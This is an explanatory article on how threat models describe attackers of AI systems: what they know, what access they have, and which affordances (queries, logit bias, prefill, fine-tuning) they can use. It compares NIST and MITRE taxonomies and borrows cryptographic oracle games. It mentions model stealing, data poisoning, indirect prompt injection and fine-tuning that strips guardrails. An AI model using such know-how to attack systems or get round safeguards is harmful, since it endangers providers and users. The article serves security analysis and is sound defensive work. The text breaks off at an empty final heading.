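# Attacker knowledge, access and affordances in AI threat models

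## What an attacker knows and what an attacker can do

A threat model is a description of the attackers a system has to withstand. In computer security it usually covers the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the target and can do to it, and the time and money available. AI researchers need threat models because a claim of robustness means little unless the attacker is specified. A language model that holds up against someone typing questions into a chat window may not hold up against someone who can retrain it. Most of the field describes attackers with three labels from security and software testing. A white-box attacker has a full view of the model's internals, a black-box attacker has no view of them, and a gray-box attacker has a partial view.

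The labels work well enough for a model whose files anyone can download, but less well for a closed model. A closed model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stay on the provider's servers. Outsiders reach the model only through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that the provider's computers will answer.

### Two attackers

Suppose two people want to attack the same closed model. The outsider has read a leaked description of its architecture (how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect) but has no account with the provider and cannot send the model any input. The customer knows nothing about the internals but has a paid account with a fine-tuning endpoint, which trains the model further on whatever data the customer uploads and keeps the resulting weights on the provider's side. Which of the two is closer to being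 a white-box attacker?

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines the labels by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. A gray-box attacker might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, so the outsider is gray-box. The customer is black-box because they know almost nothing about the system. NIST lists the ability to fine-tune separately, as a capability.

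*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the same labels by access, which reverses their order. Black-box access here means being able to send inputs and study outputs, which is more than the outsider has. Documentation falls under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access. Fine-tuning appears only under white-box access and under de facto white-box access, which lets a user run any process on the model but not copy its parameters. The customer can fine-tune, which ordinary grey-box users cannot, but has nothing like the full set of white-box powers.

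Other papers label the customer's fine-tuning endpoint differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call it black-box access because the attacker can only upload data and observe the outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserves white-box for users who can also write their own loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, also use "gray-box". These papers agree on what such an endpoint does. The labels differ because Li and colleagues look at how little the customer sees, while Casper and colleagues look at what the customer can change.

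So the question has no clear answer, and a more careful definition of "white-box" would not supply one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) refers to a "continuum between black- and white-box access", which requires some way of ranking any two attackers. The outsider has facts that the customer lacks but cannot perform some operations that the customer can, so ranking them means weighing facts against operations. How much each matters depends on the attacker's goal. The leaked description may be very useful for building a rival model, but it doesn't help an attacker change this model's behavior unless they also have access to the model.

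### Knowledge, access and affordances

Attacker knowledge consists of the facts an attacker holds about the target, such as its architecture, weights, training data or defences. Access consists of the interfaces and artefacts the attacker can reach. An affordance is one operation that access permits. For a customer with access to a fine-tuning endpoint, the affordances include uploading examples, starting a training run and querying the retrained model. A provider can remove or restrict one of these without changing the others, so it is more useful to count affordances than endpoints. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) similarly separates the aspects of a model (code, weights, training data, outputs) from the styles of access to each, such as sampling, inspecting or modifying. In those terms, an affordance is roughly one style of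 access applied to one aspect.

The word "affordance" comes from Gibson's work in ecological psychology, where it means an opportunity for action that an environment offers to a particular agent. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which lets an adult sit and a toddler climb. An attacker's affordances also depend on who the attacker is. A well-funded group can do much more with an endpoint that charges per query than a student with a free trial can. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the attacker's query budget, computing resources and time as constraints alongside the three box labels. An attacker's affordances are the things a person can do to the model, but in AI safety the word more often describes the AI system's own opportunities, which in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) are things like internet access or permission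 to run code.

Affordances also divide into read affordances, which return information about the system, and write affordances, which change its inputs, state, weights or output process. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that permission to modify a model's internals need not include permission to inspect them. Their example is ablation, in which a researcher sets part of the network to zero and watches how the behaviour changes. The researcher can do this, and learn from it, without seeing the original values.

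An attacker may also be able to write to something outside the model without being able to read it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) surveys attacks on systems that look up documents in a database before they answer. The attacker it treats as realistic can add documents to the database but cannot read or delete the existing ones. A fine-tuning customer has similar access, because they change weights that only the provider can see. An ordinary query involves both writing and reading, since the attacker writes the prompt and reads the reply.

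### Knowledge before and after the attack

Knowledge and affordances are separate, but using an affordance tends to produce knowledge. Kembery and colleagues note that access to one component of a model may let users extract information about another. For example, returned probabilities might reveal the width of a model's hidden layers, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The assumption that an attacker does not know the architecture can therefore become false during an attack.

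A threat model should specify when the attacker has each piece of knowledge. K₀ is what the attacker knows before the first query, and K₁ is what the attacker knows after the last. K₀ is an assumption of the threat model, and the difference between K₁ and K₀ is a result of the attack. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) keeps the two separate. Its black-box and grey-box attackers have identical access, since both can send any prompt and receive sampled replies. The grey-box attacker's K₀ also includes the fine-tuning procedure, the size of the training set and an auxiliary dataset. The confidential property that both attackers hope to infer can only appear in K₁.

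Without the dates, the labels become circular. An attacker who starts with only query access and ends up with the model's parameters would change from black-box to white-box. No black-box attack could then count as stealing a model, because any that succeeded would be relabelled white-box. The grey-box setting in that paper adds knowledge and holds access fixed, whereas Pelrine and colleagues use the same word for a setting that adds functions to the interface and leaves out the attacker's prior knowledge.

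### From text to the next token

The affordances a provider could offer depend on what happens between a prompt and a reply. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Bucknall and Trager's example, a model might split "computation" into "com", "put" and "ation". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the process from prompt to reply in five steps.

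1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Cat" might become 1777.
2. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, a long list of learned values, and the model adds information about the token's position.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens in the text. The values that the model computes along the way are its activations.
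4. A last matrix multiplication turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary.
5. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks one token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

The arithmetic of steps 4 and 5 is short enough to write out. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

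pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 0.73 and 0.27. Lowering T to 0.5 changes them to about 0.88 and 0.12, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1. Adding 1 to the second logit at T = 1 makes the two tokens equally likely. A caller who can set T or shift a logit can therefore alter the output process without changing the model's weights.

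A provider can open this pipeline at several points, for reading, for writing or for both.

| Point in the pipeline | What a caller might read | What a caller might write |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | – | The text that the model processes |
| Start of the reply | – | A prefill, which the model then continues |
| Activations | Values at chosen layers for a given input | Replacements for those values, or additions to them |
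| Logits | The logits themselves, or log-probabilities | A bias on chosen tokens |
| Sampling | The chosen token | Temperature and the sampling rule |
| Embedding | One vector that represents a whole text | – |
| Training data and weights | The data or the weights, which closed providers normally withhold | Further training on uploaded examples |

Prefill is text that the caller places at the start of the model's reply. It is possible because of the loop in step 5. The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and the calculation is the same whether the sampler or the caller supplied the reply's opening words.

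An API can let a caller both change a model's logits and read information about them. In its API reference, OpenAI describes a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the caller attaches to a token and the system adds to that token's logit before sampling. Values near 1 or −1 slightly raise or lower the token's probability, and values at the extremes should force or ban the token. A separate option returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that softmax produces. These carry slightly less information than the logits. At T = 1, the log-probability of token i is zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the second term is the same for every token, so the caller learns the differences between logits but not their absolute level.

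In the table, "embedding" refers to a product that providers sell. The customer sends a text and receives one fixed-length vector that represents all of it, typically for use in search. Researchers also use the word for the token vectors of step 2, which are internal to the model.

Fine-tuning lasts longer than the other write affordances. A temperature setting or logit bias applies to one request. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later query to the retrained model.

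### Structured access

Providers chose to split the pipeline this way, and their reasons explain why a single scale from black-box to white-box suits a closed model so badly. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the observation that a file of model weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and, with the right computer, a tool, which they can use to write an essay or sort posts. Anyone who downloads the file gets both. Little is lost when "white-box" covers both knowledge and affordances for a downloadable model, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can also run the model, read its activations and retrain it.

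Shevlane uses the term structured access for an arrangement that lets people use an AI system without giving them enough information to rebuild it. The developer controls the interaction, usually through the cloud. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the use controls by altering the model or making their own. Shevlane contrasts structured access with the earlier idea of structured transparency, which governs what people know about a system but not what they can do with it.

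Shevlane argues that withholding information is a poor substitute for controlling access, because no level of disclosure of technical know-how permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers, concerned about offensive output, released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online had a complete, working chatbot, and the rest could not run it at all. A developer also cannot take information back after sharing it, while a cloud provider can close an account or retire a function.

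The outsider has obtained information that the developer meant to keep secret but cannot use the tool, while the customer uses the tool with access that the developer deliberately gave. Shevlane's chapter anticipated this kind of access. It suggests that developers could let users fine-tune a model remotely, with checks on each proposed change, and could let outside researchers run interpretability tests, which examine a model's inner workings, without handing over the weights.

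The access that users get depends on the provider and the date. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post from the governance research centre GovAI, describes how OpenAI first gave GPT-3 users only the model's token predictions and later added embeddings and fine-tuning. Access can also vary between models from the same provider. OpenAI notes in its API reference that parameter support can differ from model to model, especially among newer reasoning models, so a customer who switches models may gain or lose affordances without learning anything new about either model.

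## How security taxonomies record knowledge and access

Before commercial language models existed, security researchers working on malware detectors distinguished between what an attacker knows and what an attacker can do. That distinction blurred as "white-box" and "black-box" became the standard shorthand for describing an attack.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, which people were using at the time for tasks such as spam filtering and intrusion detection. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

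Their attacker wants to get a malicious file past a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier computes a score g(x) for each file x and flags the file unless the score is below zero. The attacker starts with a malicious file x⁰ and looks for an altered version x that solves this problem:

minimise ĝ(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here ĝ is the attacker's best estimate of g, d measures how far the altered file is from the original, and d_max is the largest change the attacker can make. Knowledge determines ĝ and capability determines d_max. An attacker with perfect knowledge uses g itself. An attacker with limited knowledge knows which features the classifier looks at and what type of classifier it is, but doesn't have its learned weights or training data. This attacker collects similar files, trains a substitute classifier on them and uses the substitute's score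 as ĝ.

Biggio and colleagues modeled the attacker's knowledge and capability separately, so they could vary one without changing the other. They did this for detectors of malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and found the detectors easy to evade.

Biggio and colleagues do not fully separate knowledge from access. Among the things an attacker might know, they list the training data, the features, the type of algorithm, the trained model and feedback from the classifier, such as its labels for samples that the attacker chose. An attacker can get that feedback only by submitting samples and seeing the answers, so it depends on access. An attacker who can query the classifier can also build a better substitute by training it on the target's answers. But the capability heading covers only changes to data, so query access had to be recorded under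 knowledge. This did little harm when an attacker could only submit a file and receive a label, but the API of a closed language model may also offer temperature settings, log-probabilities and training runs.

### How the labels absorbed access

*SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), places white-box and black-box attackers under "Adversarial Capabilities", a heading that covers both the actions and the information available to an attacker. Their white-box attacker has some information about the model or its training data, which might be the weights, the network structure or only a summary of the data. Their black-box attacker knows nothing about the model. Later in the paper, they describe black-box access as the capability to send queries or collect a substitute training set, so black-box there refers to a capability, although white-box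 still refers to knowledge.

Their threshold for white-box is also low. The outsider with a leaked architecture and no account, whom NIST would call gray-box, would qualify.

Papernot and colleagues recorded the finer distinctions in a table of published attacks, with separate columns for knowledge of the model, access to its inputs and outputs, and access to the training data. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, printed images that they had altered to fool an object-recognition model, photographed the prints, and found that the model still misclassified them. The table lists this work under white-box knowledge with access "through pipeline only", because the attacker can know every weight in the model but must still submit images through a camera.

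A single column cannot record both what an attacker knows and what they can access. Oseni and Moustafa (2021), in *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, summarise published attacks in a table whose "Attacker's Knowledge" column contains either "white-box" or "black-box". They list a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues as black-box. Papernot and colleagues had listed the same work in two rows, once as a white-box attack with full access to inputs and outputs, and once as a black-box attack by someone who can supply inputs and also has the training data.

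In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) define knowledge as what the attacker "has access to or has knowledge about". They define capability as what the attacker can alter, together with the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs. This makes observing the classifier's answers a capability, whereas Biggio and colleagues counted those answers as knowledge.

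### NIST and MITRE side by side

NIST's 2025 taxonomy restores the separate headings. For predictive AI, which classifies or scores its inputs, NIST lists six attacker capabilities:

- Training data control: inserting or modifying training examples.
- Model control: changing the model's parameters.
- Testing data control: altering the inputs that the deployed model receives.
- Label limit: a restriction on whether the attacker also controls the labels of training examples.
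- Source code control: modifying the code of the learning algorithm.
- Query access: submitting inputs and receiving predictions.

The list for generative AI has four entries. Training data control, model control and query access reappear, and the new entry is resource control, which means changing documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs.

In both cases, white-box, gray-box and black-box describe knowledge separately from capability, but the two are not cleanly divided. NIST notes that access to training data, code or parameters can be crucial even for attackers who cannot modify them, because white-box attacks depend on knowing them. So in practice, most read access falls under knowledge and most write access under capability, with query access as the exception. The gray-box label is also broad, covering both attackers who know only the architecture and those who know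 the model and all its parameters but not the training data. The outsider with the leaked description therefore shares a label with someone who has downloaded a complete model from a developer that keeps its training data private.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020) as a catalogue of what adversaries do to AI systems. The July 2026 release groups their techniques under 16 tactics, or aims, ordered from reconnaissance to impact. The fourth tactic, AI Model Access, contains four techniques: querying the model through its ordinary interface, reaching it indirectly through a product built on it, interfering with the physical environment where it collects data, and gaining Full AI Model Access, which MITRE also calls "white-box" access.

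MITRE explains full access as "complete knowledge of the model architecture, its parameters, and class ontology", where the class ontology is the set of categories the model can output. MITRE then says that the adversary can copy the model and prepare attacks offline, where defenders will struggle to notice. The description of the whole tactic also mixes knowledge with access, since its levels of access range from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to a physical place.

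| What the framework records | NIST | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Query access | AI Model Inference API Access, or AI-Enabled Product or Service |
| Reading the weights | Part of the knowledge label | Full AI Model Access |
| Changing the weights | Model control | Poison AI Model, listed as an attack technique |
| Changing the training data | Training data control | Training Data Poisoning, listed as an attack technique |
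| Changing what the deployed model reads or senses | Testing data control or resource control | Physical Environment Access, or indirect prompt injection |
| Prior knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | No separate label, but techniques for gathering information |

### Where the fine-tuning customer fits

The customer with a fine-tuning endpoint is a useful test of both frameworks.

NIST's fields capture the main facts. The customer has query access and also model control, since NIST gives public fine-tuning APIs as an example of it. The customer arguably has training data control too, because uploaded examples become part of the data for a training run. The knowledge label is still black-box, so the entries together describe an attacker who can change the model without knowing its internals.

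NIST's other example of model control is openly accessible weights. A person who has downloaded a model can train it by any method without going through the developer, while a customer who fine-tunes it through the provider cannot. The only NIST field that could reflect this difference is the knowledge label. That label might show that one attacker has seen the weights and the other has not, but it cannot record the provider's checks on uploaded data or the choice of training method. NIST describes query access in more detail, saying that it varies with how much control the caller has over generation, such as temperature or logit bias, and with how much information the caller gets back, such as log-probabilities. It makes no similar distinctions for model control, which varies at least as widely.

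In MITRE's catalogue, AI Model Inference API Access covers the queries of a customer who can fine-tune a provider's model, but MITRE doesn't mention fine-tuning in any of its four access techniques. Full AI Model Access does not fit, because the customer knows neither the architecture nor the parameters. Fine-tuning appears under Poison AI Model, which MITRE places under the tactics of staging an attack and of persistence, meaning keeping a foothold in a system. It also appears in an entry on obtaining generative AI tools, because adversaries may use models fine-tuned to remove their guardrails. MITRE therefore records fine-tuning as something an adversary does. Customers of a provider that sells fine-tuning get the same access entry as customers of one that does not, and the difference appears only once somebody carries out an attack.

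This is partly because ATLAS is meant for defenders, who need a list of actions to recognise an attack in progress. MITRE's list also has an advantage over NIST's labels because it can record changes over time. MITRE notes that an adversary may use different levels of access during one attack, and its catalogue includes techniques for discovering a model's family or output categories by querying it. An analyst could use these entries to record how the customer got from K₀ to K₁.

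NIST's capability list and MITRE's access techniques also both lack an entry for how many queries or training runs the attacker can carry out.

### The access that attackers would have in practice

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues ran an anonymous 43-question survey asking people who build AI systems what outsiders can access. They recruited through social media, professional Slack groups and personal contacts. They wanted people who worked directly with models or data, so they did not send the questionnaire to those who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Of the 271 practitioners who took part, 201 answered every question.

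The survey covered third-party access to four things: training data, queries, model weights and outputs. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of participants, let outsiders only submit queries and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave no access. Only 1.8% allowed access to everything, and another 1.8% to everything except the training data. These shares are probably somewhat low, because a quarter of participants left at least one of the four questions blank. The conditions for a white-box evasion attack, in which the attacker has the model and can query it, held for 4.1% of participants. The figure rose to 34.6% without the requirement to have the model.

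Some access arrangements do not fit naturally on a scale from white-box to black-box. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the outputs, which is write access without read access. In roughly another 10%, they could see outputs but could not choose the inputs. Grosse and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely studied attacks under this second arrangement, even though it occurred more often than full access to the weights.

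They also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published attacks need. For this, they used existing surveys of 11 black-box evasion papers and 40 papers on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many | Participants allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
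| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

Practitioners tended to allow very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the papers assumed something in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. The table supports a milder version of that claim. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with a higher limit or no limit, and about 24% of participants ran such a system. The papers therefore apply to some real systems, but they provide little evidence about attackers limited to 50 queries.

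There was a similar mismatch for attacks on training data. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data. Direct public access to training data was rare, at 6.6%, so Grosse and colleagues used the share of data that came from public sources as a rough guide to how much an outsider might tamper with. That share was in the range the papers assumed for fewer than 11% of participants.

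Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much access a system gave and how much its builders knew about security. They suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more. This fits closed language models, whose developers offer fine-tuning endpoints because customers will pay for them.

The survey relied on participants' descriptions of their own systems, and an attacker may find routes that the builders don't know about. Most participants worked for companies with headquarters in Europe or North America. The results describe models that companies were building and running in 2023, many of them trained on small datasets. The four access categories don't include an outsider who can retrain a model without seeing its weights. The figures are good evidence that full access is rare for ordinary commercial systems, but they don't show what customers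 of a large language-model provider can do.

### Why the coarse labels persist

Despite these gaps, there are good reasons to keep the three labels. A label fits in one column of a table, so readers can easily pick out the black-box attacks in Oseni and Moustafa's list. Papernot and colleagues, by contrast, needed six rows and three columns just to describe attackers who target a finished model. Broad labels also make it easier to compare groups. The survey's most memorable result, 4.1% against 34.6%, compares white-box with black-box. If Grosse and colleagues had divided 271 people among dozens of detailed attacker profiles, most of the groups would have been too small to compare.

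Shared terms also help organisations that have to act on the research. NIST wrote its taxonomy partly to give the machine-learning and security communities a common vocabulary. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) describes mapping that taxonomy to the agency's existing catalogue of security controls. A short list of categories that everyone recognises makes this kind of work much easier.

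The labels are also useful for setting a worst case. NIST says that the main reason to study white-box attacks, despite their strong assumptions, is to test systems against the most capable adversary and to evaluate defences. If a classifier withstands an attacker who knows every weight, it should also withstand one who knows less, so evaluators don't have to work out exactly how much a weaker attacker knows. That reasoning holds only if both attackers can do the same things to the system. A white-box test that uses only prompts gives a developer no direct evidence about attacks by a customer who can fine-tune the model.

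## Oracle games in cryptography and machine learning

Cryptographers describe an attacker's knowledge and access separately. They assume that every attacker knows almost everything about the system, and distinguish attackers by the operations each can ask the system to perform.

### Everything but the key

The assumption goes back to August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published a survey of military cryptography in 1883. He set six requirements for any system that armies might use over the telegraph. The second was that the system should not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public, including the algorithm. They don't have to publish the algorithm,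 but the system has to remain secure if somebody does.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, all attackers have the same knowledge, K₀, before their first query. K₀ contains the algorithms and any public keys but no secret keys. Two threat models with the same goal can therefore differ only in what the attacker can do and how much time and computing power they have.

In a closed language model, the weights are the closest thing to a key, because the developer's control over the model depends on keeping them secret. The architecture would be treated as public, so the outsider with the leaked description would be no better informed than any other attacker. But the weights make a poor key by the standard Petitcolas draws from Kerckhoffs, that every secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A company can easily replace a stolen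 key, but replacing stolen weights means training another model, and the thief's copy would still work. The provider also uses the weights to compute every answer it sells, and some of those answers can reveal part of the weights, as attacks that extract a model's last layer have shown.

### The indistinguishability game

In a security definition, an oracle is a procedure that the attacker can call but not inspect. Cryptographers use oracles in games between an attacker and a challenger, a program that runs the system as specified. Shoup (2004) describes the usual definition, in which a system is secure if, for every efficient attacker, the probability of a particular event is very close to a target value such as 0 or 1/2.

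The standard privacy game is for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key pk but only the holder of the secret key sk can decrypt it. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) sets out the game as follows.

1. The challenger generates pk and sk and gives the attacker pk.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, x₀ and x₁.
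3. The challenger flips a fair coin b, encrypts x_b and sends the attacker the resulting ciphertext y, known as the challenge.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The lengths must match because encryption does not hide how long a message is. The attacker's score is the advantage:

Adv = 2 · Pr[the guess is correct] − 1

An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, one who is right 75% of the time has 0.5, and one who is always right has 1. The scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/kᶜ as the security parameter k, which sets the size of the keys, increases.

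This standard is demanding because the attacker chooses both messages and needs to learn only one bit. A scheme that meets it also hides partial information, such as whether a message is "yes" or "no".

Bellare and colleagues define three attackers, who differ only in when they can call a decryption oracle.

| Attacker | Decryption oracle before the challenge | Decryption oracle after the challenge |
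|---|---|---|
| Chosen-plaintext (CPA) | No | No |
| Non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext (CCA1) | Yes | No |
| Adaptive chosen-ciphertext (CCA2) | Yes | Yes, for anything except y |

A^O(K₀) denotes an attacker A who starts with knowledge K₀ and can call oracle O. The CPA attacker is A(pk), where pk is the public key, and the CCA2 attacker is A^Dec(pk), where Dec is the decryption oracle.

The table has no column for encryption because anyone with the public key can encrypt messages without help. In secret-key encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a chosen-plaintext attacker, who lacks the key, needs an encryption oracle. The attacker's ability to encrypt therefore comes from knowledge in public-key encryption and from access in secret-key encryption. Similarly, people who have downloaded a language model's weights can run it themselves, while customers have to call the provider.

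### One call to the oracle

A small example using ElGamal, a public-key scheme, shows how much an oracle can matter. ElGamal does its arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long. This example uses p = 23, so anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, but the steps are the same.

The recipient publishes p, a base g = 2 and the number h = gˣ, where x = 6 is the secret key. Since 2⁶ = 64, h is 18. To encrypt the message 9, the sender picks a random number k = 3 and computes two values:

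c₁ = gᵏ = 2³ = 8

c₂ = 9 · hᵏ = 9 · 18³ = 9 · 13 = 117, which leaves 2

The ciphertext is (8, 2). The factor 13 hides the message. The recipient can recompute this factor from c₁ and the secret key, because 8⁶ also leaves a remainder of 13. The recipient can then divide it out to get 9.

Suppose the attacker's two messages were 9 and 3, and the challenge is (8, 2). With large numbers in a suitable group, cryptographers know of no efficient way for a CPA attacker to tell which message the challenge encrypts. A CCA2 attacker doubles the second value and asks the oracle to decrypt (8, 4). The rules forbid only (8, 2), so the oracle has to answer. It returns 18, which is double the original message, so that message was 9. If the message had been 3, the oracle would have returned 6.

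Attackers in the chosen-plaintext (CPA) and adaptive chosen-ciphertext (CCA2) games know the same things before the game starts. But the CCA2 attacker can also query a decryption oracle, and a single call can raise its advantage from about 0 to 1.

A CCA1 attacker cannot do this, because they lose access to the decryption oracle before they receive the challenge. They could prepare by asking for the decryption of (8, 1), which is 16, and later decrypt any ciphertext that begins with 8 by multiplying its second value by 16. For the challenge, this gives 2 · 16 = 32 ≡ 9 (mod 23). But they would have to guess in advance that the sender would pick k = 3, and with a realistic prime the chance of guessing k correctly is negligible.

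Bellare and colleagues defend letting an attacker decrypt everything except the one message they want, though they acknowledge that this may seem contrived. They argue that protocols for exchanging session keys effectively create this situation, and that schemes which meet the strict definition are safer to build other systems on.

Real attackers can also manage with a much weaker oracle. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) describes an attack using an oracle that gives one bit per query, indicating whether a ciphertext decrypts to a message in the format the standard requires. A server that reacts differently to badly formatted messages is such an oracle. By choosing each ciphertext based on earlier answers, an attacker can perform RSA private-key operations, such as decrypting a captured message, without learning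 the key. The attack worked against SSL 3.0, a protocol for securing web connections, and needed roughly a million queries for a 1024-bit key. Servers provided this oracle unintentionally, so an inventory of an attacker's access has to include error messages and other side effects as well as the functions the provider advertises.

### Goals and timing

Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker's goal as well as its knowledge and oracles. Bellare and colleagues pair their three attackers with two goals. One is to learn something about an encrypted message. The other is to turn its ciphertext into a different ciphertext that decrypts to a related message, as the doubling trick did. A scheme that resists such tampering is called non-malleable.

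The attacker's goal can matter more than the oracle. Bellare and colleagues start with a scheme that keeps messages private against CCA1 attackers and alter it so that each ciphertext contains an encryption of the message followed by an encryption of its bitwise complement (every 0 becomes 1 and every 1 becomes 0). The recipient decrypts only the first half. They prove that the altered scheme still keeps messages private against CCA1 attackers, but an attacker with no oracle can swap the two halves to produce a valid ciphertext of the complement. They also prove that a scheme can resist tampering by CPA attackers but fail to keep messages private against CCA1 attackers. Privacy against CCA2 attackers guarantees both privacy and resistance to tampering against all three kinds of attacker.

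The timing of decryption calls also matters, because extra calls at one stage of an attack cannot always make up for missing calls at another. Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, limit the attacker to i decryption calls before the challenge and j after it. For any m and n, they construct a scheme that is secure against m early calls with any number of late ones, and against n late calls with any number of early ones, but not against m + 1 early calls together with n + 1 late ones. Early calls help the attacker choose the two challenge messages, while late calls can depend on the challenge itself. Stating only the total number of permitted calls would hide this difference, and an attacker with only early calls cannot be ranked against one with only late calls.

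### Privacy games for trained models

Machine-learning researchers borrowed these games to study what a trained model reveals about its training data. By 2022 they had produced many versions, with small differences in wording that changed the results. In *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023) collected these versions and put them into one notation.

The running example is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model on records of patients with an infectious disease, finding that a person's record was in the training set reveals that they had the disease. The game has five steps.

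1. The challenger draws n records from a distribution D to form the training set S.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin b.
3. If b = 0, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. If b = 1, the challenger draws z afresh from D.
4. The challenger trains a model θ on S with the training algorithm T.
5. The attacker receives T, D, n, θ and z, and guesses b.

The advantage is again 2 · Pr[the guess is correct] − 1. This attacker is white-box because it holds the model θ itself, and it is written A(T, D, n, θ, z) in the notation for attackers with oracles. For a black-box attacker, Salem and colleagues remove θ from the attacker's inputs and supply an oracle that returns the model's output on any x. The oracle can return a confidence for every label or only the most likely label. It can also stop answering after N queries, which gives the attacker a query budget.

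The black-box attacker in Salem and colleagues' games still knows the training algorithm and the distribution of the data. NIST might well call this attacker gray-box, but the label hardly matters in a game, because the notation shows what the attacker is given (in the brackets) and what it can query (in the superscript). Most of Salem and colleagues' examples of gray-box attackers involve extra facts, such as the architecture or the public model the developer started from, and these go in the brackets. If a black-box attacker steals the model, θ moves from the superscript to the brackets.

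#### Winning without the model

A high success rate means little if the attacker could have guessed the answer anyway. Salem and colleagues therefore give a more general formula, in which G is the success rate of someone who uses only prior knowledge:

Adv = (Pr[the guess is correct] − G) / (1 − G)

If 80% of patients share some attribute, always guessing that attribute is right 80% of the time. An attack that is right 90% of the time has an advantage of (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.5.

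Small changes to a game can spoil the baseline. Suppose that step 3 is changed so that a fresh record from D is redrawn if it is already in S. Suppose also that half of all draws from D produce the same record x₀, and the rest are spread evenly over many others. A training set of ten records almost certainly contains x₀, so under the redrawing rule a non-member is almost never x₀. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever they see x₀, and "non-member" otherwise, has an advantage of about 0.499 without looking at the model, and the game would wrongly count this as a leak.

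*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) shows that what the score measures also depends on what the challenger holds fixed between repetitions. If the trained model is fixed, the score measures that model's leakage, which is what the auditor of a released product wants to know. If the record is fixed and the model is retrained on new data, the score measures the average risk to one person. Fixing both the record and the other training data comes closest to the worst case that differential privacy covers. The attacker can have the same black-box access in every version, so when two papers report different success rates for "black-box membership inference", their results may not conflict.

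### A game for a whole AI system

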